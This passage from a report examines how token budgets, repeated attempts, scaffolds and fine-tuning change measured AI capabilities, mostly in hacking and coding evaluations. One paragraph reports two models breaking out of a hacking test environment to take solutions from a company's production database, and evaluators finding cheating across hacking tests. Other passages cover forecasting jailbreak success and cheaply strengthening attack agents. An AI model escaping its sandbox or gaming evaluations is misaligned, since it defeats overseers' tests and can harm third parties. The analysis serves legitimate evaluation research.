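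In July, AISI added that no model had completed *The Last Ones* with a budget below 30 million tokens. So a developer who claimed in May that these models could not finish the attack would have been right for a budget of 10 million tokens but wrong for 100 million. Neither result establishes how well the models would do against a real company, because the simulated networks are small and nobody defends them.

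### Why budgets cut off the longest tasks first

A token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the time that skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model had used to complete it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Tasks that took people longer also took models more tokens, even in the cheapest successful runs. AISI describes the relationship as a power law:

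tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α

with a fitted exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If it is 0.7, the task needs about five times as many.

Suppose a model needs 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. A half-hour task then needs 1 million tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million leaves 1.5 million for mistakes. An eight-hour task needs 16 million, so under the same cap the scaffold stops the model less than a sixth of the way through. The evaluator records this as a failure, the same as for a task the model could never have done. With a cap of 50 million, the model could finish tasks of up to 25 hours if nothing went wrong.

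Token use rises more steeply with task length in AISI's rounded examples than its exponent implies. In the examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. That is about a thousand times as many tokens for an hour-long task as for a one-minute task, but an exponent of 1.0 or less implies at most 60 times as many. The examples fit better if human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, rather than tokens growing as human time to that power. Long tasks run out of tokens first under either reading, but the two readings imply different increases in measured capability from a larger budget. Individual tasks also vary a great deal around the trend, and AISI has tested it only for hacking and software.

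### Task time horizons depend on the budget

A larger token budget also lengthens a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, which AISI sets at 80%. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the estimated horizon on hacking exercises six or seven times longer. It rose from about 2 hours to about 14 for the most advanced models, and from 40 minutes to 4 hours for one other recent model.

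The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months, although AISI fitted the earlier trend to a different period. Estimates of how long a bound will last therefore depend on the budget at which the doubling time was measured.

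AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare new models with old ones. In May it explained that without the cap, the latest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. But the cap could understate a model's capability. AISI has six exercises that take experts at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

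AISI got the 14-hour figure by fitting a curve that relates success to task length. The longest exercise in the set in May took 12 hours, so the estimate goes beyond anything AISI had tested unless it added longer exercises by July. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the May results, in which Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. This may be partly because the fit includes short exercises that models fail, and because the July figure follows the trend across several models. AISI's results are good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon a lot, but they do not establish the exact length for the best models.

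The human completion times also add error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its exercises and used estimates for the rest. Its estimate for *The Last Ones* rose from 14 hours in the paper by Folkerts and colleagues to about 20 hours in the July post.

### What newer models do with extra tokens

A newer model can score higher on the same benchmark because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it, to exclude lucky one-off successes. They estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The reliability and efficiency estimates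 cover only tasks within a model's reach.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

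Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, with the largest gain in hacking. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, reach improved most on the hardest tasks.

A developer therefore cannot assume that a token limit that was safe for one model will be safe for the next. In hacking, the newest model needed about a quarter of the output tokens, so it could do roughly four times as much useful work within the same limit. It could also solve exercises that the older models had failed at every budget tested. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

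### One long attempt or several short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them on one long attempt (serial compute) or divide them among ten separate attempts (parallel compute). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's largest budget. They scored the ten short attempts by pass@10, which assumes the user can pick out the right answer.

Ten short attempts did better on average on all five main benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the researchers counted any score above the overall median as a success. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Longer attempts had barely improved HealthBench results, so an evaluator who tested only longer attempts would have concluded that extra compute did not help on that benchmark.

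Whether one long attempt or several shorter ones work better also depends on the total token budget. On HealthBench, ten attempts overtook one at about 23,000 tokens in total, and on Humanity's Last Exam at about 219,000. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts pulled ahead only at several million tokens or more, close to the largest budgets tested. A programming task needs a certain amount of work before any answer is possible, and an attempt with a tenth of the tokens may end first. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with a single long attempt.

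Other researchers have found a similar pattern in longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how agents' solutions to open-ended problems improved as they used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed and eventually fell behind independent attempts with the same total budget. Human contestants on such problems improved at an increasing rate. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) likewise reports that, in coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, several shorter sessions could beat a single long one. It notes that a long work history can make an agent perform worse or stop too soon. Restarting the agent from its old conversation may not help, because it then resumes at the point where it had decided to stop.

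Agents also leave tokens unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects and could always check their remaining tokens, computing resources and time. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. If a developer reports that a model failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, readers also need to know how many tokens the model used.

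Feedback can keep a model searching for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and on the other three main benchmarks the difference was not statistically significant. Real research questions have no answer key, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably overstates what a user would gain on them.

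### Projects that take people weeks

*MirrorCode* tests much larger budgets. The research group Epoch AI built this benchmark with METR to find the largest software project a model can complete alone. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code or using the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its work against example tests. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the model has not seen.

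Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI treats as near-perfect rather than a strict pass. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. At a steady rate of spending, a $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after about 33 minutes. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

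Clark (2026) quotes the overall results in *Import AI 466*. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run passed every test, and for another four the best run passed more than 99% of them. Models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats code. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%.

MirrorCode shows how much a model can do with a very large budget, but its results do not separate the effect of the budget from the effect of a better model. The tasks also suit AI unusually well, since the original program provides an exact specification and the model can test its work at any time. Models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had apparently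 memorised.

The benchmark now has two sets of limits. The original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs and set no time limit. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which would have ended the 19-day run early. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores, which also cover different selections of programs and programming languages.

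Long runs also give a model more time to find a way to cheat. Clark describes how two OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a lot of inference compute to break out of the test environment. They then took solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A score obtained this way does not measure how well the models can do the exercises, although the break-in showed considerable hacking skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of any success that comes late in a run before adding it to a capability curve.

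The newest model in AISI's published budget comparisons dates from April 2026. As of late November, AISI's blog listed no comparable test of a model released since July, although the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra for other behaviour. In the existing comparisons, newer models usually gained more from large budgets in hacking and mathematics, so current models may gain more from extra tokens than these results show. A developer that needs a bound for a current model would have to measure how that model's performance changes with its token budget.

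## Does more compute stop helping at some point?

If a model's capability curve is flat beyond 10 million tokens, a bound measured at 10 million also holds at 100 million, as long as the tools and the way of using the model stay the same. If the curve is still rising, the developer has to state the token budget as part of the bound. Results published in 2026 provide evidence for both cases.

The phrase "diminishing returns" adds to the confusion because it also describes curves that never level off. When a score rises with the logarithm of the token budget, as it did in the hacking tests, each extra token adds less than the one before, but each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points for a user who can pay for it. A developer can therefore drop the token limit from a bound only if extra tokens add nothing.

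### Signs of a plateau

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, makes the broadest case that gains level off. Ruiloba Portilla examined whether heavy use of inference compute could undermine legal limits on training compute, plotting many models' benchmark scores against the tokens they used and averaging the scores of the ten best models in each range of token use. In every half-year period examined, the averages rose more slowly as token use increased, then stopped rising. However, on most benchmarks the plateau began at higher token counts in later periods, so a plateau found for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

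Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. The example given implies a smaller factor. Models trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with 10^25 needed 111,300, about one-fourteenth as many. If the models with less training are also smaller, each of their tokens takes less computation, so their inference compute is less than 14 times as high.

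How much a model gains from each extra token also depends on the task. OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

Individual models' scores sometimes level off too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that much larger token budgets barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But those experiments allowed 2.5 and 5 million tokens, and AISI found hacking exercises that models could solve only with more than 10 million. *OpenRUA* (2026) found diminishing returns for agents that control robots, within the budgets it tested.

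### Signs of continued growth

McFadyen and colleagues, whose tests at large budgets the previous section described, checked whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget allowed (the cap). They compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated anything below 1 point as a plateau.

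| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | all 6 |
| Hacking exercises | 50 million | all 10 |
| *The Last Ones* | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | most of the newer ones, but not the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | some, with no clear pattern |
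| HealthBench | 10 million | none of 6 |

One or two late successes can decide the result. Growth of 1 point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points over the final doubling of the budget. Each TerminalBench curve covers 430 attempts, so two successes in that final doubling are enough to count as growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per curve, one is enough. The test is therefore better at detecting whether a curve has stopped rising than at measuring how fast it rises.

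Two models reached a plateau on *The Last Ones*, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, which is some evidence of a bound on that model. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps, so its plateau mostly reflects how little of the test was left, and it might have kept improving on a harder network.

*When Agents Slow Down* offers evidence at 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code. All four agent systems kept finding better solutions as their budgets grew, even after they fell behind independent attempts. The researchers measured progress in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, on which the gain from independent attempts has a neat derivation. If one user makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first user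 has it with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, those odds correspond to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 Elo points on any task. Elo measures how often one solution beats another, not by how much, so a 400-point gain may reflect only a tiny improvement in the solution.

A single long run can level off even when splitting the same token budget across several sessions would still improve the result. Once an agent gains less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a user would do better to start a fresh session. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which corresponds to having the better solution about 82% of the time.

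### Why the results differ

Ruiloba Portilla's averages combine different models at each level of token use. A model may use many tokens because it is good at long reasoning, or because it is wordy or stuck, so the averages could flatten even if every model in them would benefit from a larger budget. They could also rise only because newer, better models use more tokens. The averages help track the field as a whole, but they can't be used to find where any one model stops improving.

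The number of tokens a model uses is also different from the number it is allowed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens were not more successful. Hard tasks and wrong turns both use tokens, so this doesn't mean a larger allowance is useless. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) assumes that a larger allowance keeps helping until the score approaches a ceiling specific to the model and task. The curves from McFadyen and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of an allowance, since each curve covers one model and includes every success within each budget.

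The tasks also differ. Many of the benchmarks in the pooled analysis consist of short-answer questions, where a model may run out of useful things to consider fairly soon. The benchmarks with the clearest continued growth are long jobs in which an agent runs commands, sees the results and corrects its mistakes. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates spending more tokens on the same work from spending more because the work is larger. Token caps cut off the longest jobs first, so the curve for a benchmark with jobs of many lengths can keep rising just because each larger budget lets more of them finish.

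Some plateaus come from the test set-up. An agent that uses 20,000 tokens per turn and has a limit of 100 turns can never use more than 2 million tokens, so its curve will be flat from that point even if the stated budget is 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues list time limits and poor handling of long contexts as other possible causes. An agent that loses track of its earlier work may spend its remaining tokens repeating it.

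Agents also stop too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable artifacts that take little compute to run. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent ended the run by marking the task complete. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Other runs hit the token limit, and some agents improved substantially once the researchers stopped enforcing it.

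Early stopping may explain part of the pattern in the table above. Models without feedback usually stopped early by repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of attempts used the whole budget, and it was the only main benchmark on which every model was still improving. HealthBench scores rose sharply when the researchers divided the tokens among ten attempts, so the HealthBench plateau applies only to long single attempts.

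The evidence that more compute keeps helping is stronger for hacking and command-line work, where the tests followed single models to large budgets. A plateau is more plausible for short questions, but even there a developer would need to check separate attempts before stating a capability bound without a compute budget.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Extra reasoning can make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where this happens. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when it reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions.

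R1's fall appeared when the researchers left the length of its reasoning open, but not when they asked for particular amounts. In the open version, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so R1 may have written more when its reasoning had already gone wrong. Opus 4 got worse under both methods.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models relied less on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models a few example students largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, Opus 4's score rose, fell and then recovered as the requested amount of reasoning increased. A tester who stopped during the fall would have missed the recovery. Gema and colleagues found no such declines on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and on their own tasks the effect varied by model.

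When longer reasoning lowers a model's scores, further training can reverse the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answered questions about sound recordings worse, or no better, when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, longer reasoning raised their scores.

Users can leave extra compute unused, so a decline of this kind doesn't lower the capability bound. It does affect testing, because the largest compute budget may not produce the highest score. Evaluators should therefore try several reasoning lengths and count the best result.

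### Predicting performance beyond the tested range

Testing at very large budgets is expensive, and evaluators would like to predict the results from cheaper runs. The simplest method, log-linear extrapolation, is to plot the score against the logarithm of the budget and extend a straight line. If the score is S₀ at a tested budget B₀ and rises by m points per tenfold increase, then

S(B) = S₀ + m × log₁₀(B/B₀)

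and the budget needed to reach a target score T is

B = B₀ × 10^((T − S₀)/m)

A hypothetical model scores 30% at 10 million tokens and gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. To reach 50%, it needs 20 more points, which would take 1.67 tenfold increases, or about 46 times the budget. The table shows how this multiple changes with other rates of gain.

| Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Tokens needed to reach 50% | Predicted score at 100 million tokens |
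|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.16 billion | 38% |
| 12 | 464 million | 42% |
| 16 | 178 million | 46% |

The budget needed to reach 50% differs by a factor of 18 between the lowest and highest slopes, but the predicted score at 100 million tokens differs by only 8 points. A developer can therefore predict the score at a stated budget more reliably than the number of tokens an attacker would need.

Slopes of 8 and 16 could easily come from the same model by chance. Suppose the estimate of 12 comes from 100 attempts, 12 of which first succeeded between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The standard error is then about 3 points, so 8 and 16 are each only a little more than one standard error from 12.

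The shape of the curve is uncertain too. The invented model scored 18% at 1 million tokens and 30% at 10 million. A standard S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 185 million tokens if its ceiling is 100%, but never reaches 50% if its ceiling is 45%. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how agents' scores rise with working time, found that a straight line on a log scale fitted worst by far, because many tasks reached a ceiling during the test. Several kinds of S-curve fitted almost equally well, so the researchers chose between them by reasoning about how agents learn.

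*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines the individual tasks behind a straight-line rise in average success. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little on a log scale, so its chance of success rises steeply around a particular budget. If these budgets are spread evenly on the log scale across a benchmark's tasks, average success rises in a straight line. The line bends where tasks become sparser, which depends on the tasks the benchmark's designers chose. The researchers could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a newer model would solve, and safety bounds often depend on that prediction.

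**Repeated attempts.** For separate attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* fitted a different law. The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is roughly

c(k) = exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The value of a fixes the score on one attempt, and b determines how quickly further attempts help. In the study, the open-weights model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A curve through those two results has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21, and predicts about 70% with 2,500 attempts, which the researchers did not test.

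This law always approaches 100%, so it cannot reveal a plateau below that. It also did not closely fit some of the study's curves. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was nothing to extrapolate from.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why such fits go wrong when samples are small. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The failure rate also falls more slowly once only the hardest problems are left, so a fit to the early results can overestimate later success.

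Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they instead model how success rates vary across problems. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, fit it to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k. They also give more of the attempts to the hardest problems, which largely determine the shape of the curve at high k. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than older methods did. The method assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover a user who learns from failures.

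**Rare events.** Attackers can vary their prompts as well as repeat them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how effective the best of a very large number of prompts will be. They first measure how often each test prompt produces the unwanted output, because a prompt that nearly always fails may still work occasionally. They convert that probability p to a score

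ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a line to the ten highest scores. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores should often rise by a steady amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the best 1 in 100 prompts work at least 1.1% of the time (ψ = −1.5) and the best 1 in 1,000 at least 8.5% (ψ = −0.9). The score ψ rises by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in rarity, so the best 1 in 100,000 should work at least 48% of the time (ψ = 0.3). An evaluator could forecast this without seeing such a prompt. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for an extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a large error in a safety bound. The forecast also assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the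 old ones, and a skilled attacker would look for better ones.

AISI is working on a way to decide how much testing is enough. A **minimum informative budget** would be one at which a model's reach (the set of tasks it can solve) has stopped growing with more compute, so evaluators could no longer attribute a low score to a lack of tokens. To find this budget, evaluators have to test beyond it on at least some tasks. Even the largest budgets that McFadyen and colleagues used were too small for this on TerminalBench and the hacking exercises. The budget also depends on the task set. If the longest exercise takes a person 12 hours, reach can stop growing because the set contains nothing longer.

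### What percentile boundaries measure

Another way to estimate a limit is to look at what thousands of existing models have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate "capability boundaries" for open-weights models on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute used in a model's initial training, the boundary is the score that 98% of the finished models do not exceed. These models have been through further training, such as fine-tuning to follow instructions. The fitted boundary is an S-curve:

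q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + β × log₁₀ C)))

Here C is the training compute, y₀ is the lowest level, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point too low as for being a point too high. At 10^24 operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

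The researchers had good reasons not to use the highest score. The maximum tends to rise as people release more models, even if the models are no better on average, and one suspicious result can determine it. For example, one model built on the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on it scored 36%. A gap that large may mean the top model had trained on the test.

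These boundaries hold fairly well for later models. The researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This helps someone planning a training run judge what a competent team is likely to achieve.

A capability bound has to cover more than this boundary does. About 2% of models lie above the boundary by design, and an attacker can choose one of them. The boundary is plotted against training compute, so it does not show what a model could do with a larger token budget. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an under-represented type of model could score above the boundary. On the mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving as training methods improved. For models with 13 billion parameters, their estimate rose from 3% to 94%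 between the earliest and latest models in the data.

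## How far do tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning move the bound?

Besides buying more tokens, a user can get more from a model by writing a better scaffold, adding tools or, if they have access to the weights, training it further. On some tasks these changes cost very little and make a large difference. The capability curves from McFadyen and colleagues leave out these gains because every model ran in the same simple scaffold.

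### What an attacker can add for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 GPU-hours of computing and no help from experts or stronger models. That is equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The agent was an open-weights model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, running in an existing scaffold. Wei and colleagues used exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students, 54 for improving the agent and 36 for testing it. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test exercises on a single attempt, with up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt.

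The attacker can use this compute to improve the agent before an attack (adaptation-time compute) or to run the agent against the target (deployment-time compute). The best split depends on whether the attacker can retry. In what Wei and colleagues call a non-stateful environment, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can start again as often as they like. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt in a stateful environment.

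They tested five ways to improve the agent:

| Method | When the attacker spends the compute | Works with only one attempt? | Cost, or what 8 GPU-hours buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | During the task | No | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds per attempt | During the task | Yes | No further gain after 40 rounds, at 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Revising the prompt after failures | During the task | No | Up to 15 revisions |
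| Training the model on its own successes | Beforehand | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test |
| Redesigning the agent's workflow | Beforehand | Yes | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the final test |

Using 8 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to at least 81%. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply repeating the attempt.

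Part of this gain comes from allowing more attempts, since the baseline is for one. That is a fair comparison for an attacker who can retry, but the 40% does not apply to tasks that allow only one attempt, where the gains were smaller. The exercises were fairly easy and the model is now old, so the figure may not hold for current models. But a real attacker could do things that Wei and colleagues ruled out, such as giving the agent a web browser or studying its failures by hand.

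Improving the agent beforehand looks expensive on this budget because the attacker has only one set of exercises to solve. Collecting the successful runs and training on them took about 6 of the 7.1 GPU-hours, or at most $27. An attacker who used the improved agent on 100 similar targets would pay about 27 cents per target for this preparation. A limit on compute per attack could therefore leave out most of the attacker's spending unless it also covered preparation.

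Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 runs, which were the agent's successes from one attempt at each of the 54 development exercises. After five passes through the data, the model did better than the original on the test exercises at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, it scored higher on the development exercises with a single attempt, but its solutions had become less varied and it scored lower when allowed many attempts. A developer who fine-tunes a model to find its limits therefore has to test it with both a single attempt and many attempts.

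Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. According to their survey, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts when testing its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither company varied any of the other four methods.

### Earlier estimates

Project Naptime, a 2024 Google project, had already shown how much a scaffold could matter by raising GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests from 5% to 100%. In a buffer overflow, oversized input overwrites other parts of a program's memory. The tests came from Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, in which a model receives the source code of a small program and has to find an input that exploits or crashes it. In Meta's original setup, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning or running the program.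 Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

When Glazunov and Brand let the same model reason at length and use their tools, it scored 71% on a single attempt, so the scaffold accounts for most of the rise. Meta's result was accurate for its own test conditions but a poor guide to what the model could do with ordinary tools. Even so, every test program was certain to contain a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers much. Willison recounts in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the project's successor, Big Sleep, later found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite.

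A score on one benchmark is hard to compare with a score on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after someone adds a tool or a better prompt, and an unimproved model would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

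CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

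Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can afford either sum than can afford $50 million. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous.

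The gains depend heavily on the task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a minimum gain and have little confidence in any single estimate, so the typical size is more informative than any one figure. Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake, because Davidson and colleagues did not establish how much the improvements add when combined.

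Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same measure to reasoning training. The central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from 1 to 100. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Gains were larger in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

### How much scaffolds matter for newer models

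*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs models in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. The paper estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress. A capability bound that assumes a spending limit could therefore be far too low if the user finds a better scaffold. However, the comparison is mostly with one general-purpose scaffold, and some of the specialised ones may be too closely tailored to their own benchmark to work elsewhere.

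Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after controlling for cost and benchmark. Other studies have found the reverse. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold in nearly all of its scientific tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks, in which the model explained more of the variation, although the design still mattered for any given model. These results can all be right, because scaffolds will account for more of the variation in a study that includes very different scaffolds and fairly similar models. The studies also used different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured performance at a given price, while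 the other two compared scores.

For a capability bound, whether some scaffold lets the model complete the dangerous task matters more than the model's average score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. It gives an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation is larger across scaffolds than across models. If two scaffolds each solve 50 of 100 tasks, but only 30 of those tasks are the same, a user who can try both will solve 70. An evaluator who compared only the average scores would see no difference between the scaffolds.

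In a more controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of everyday assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The scaffolds were a simple loop, one that writes a plan before acting, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 varied the most, with a gap of 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds on the harder tasks.

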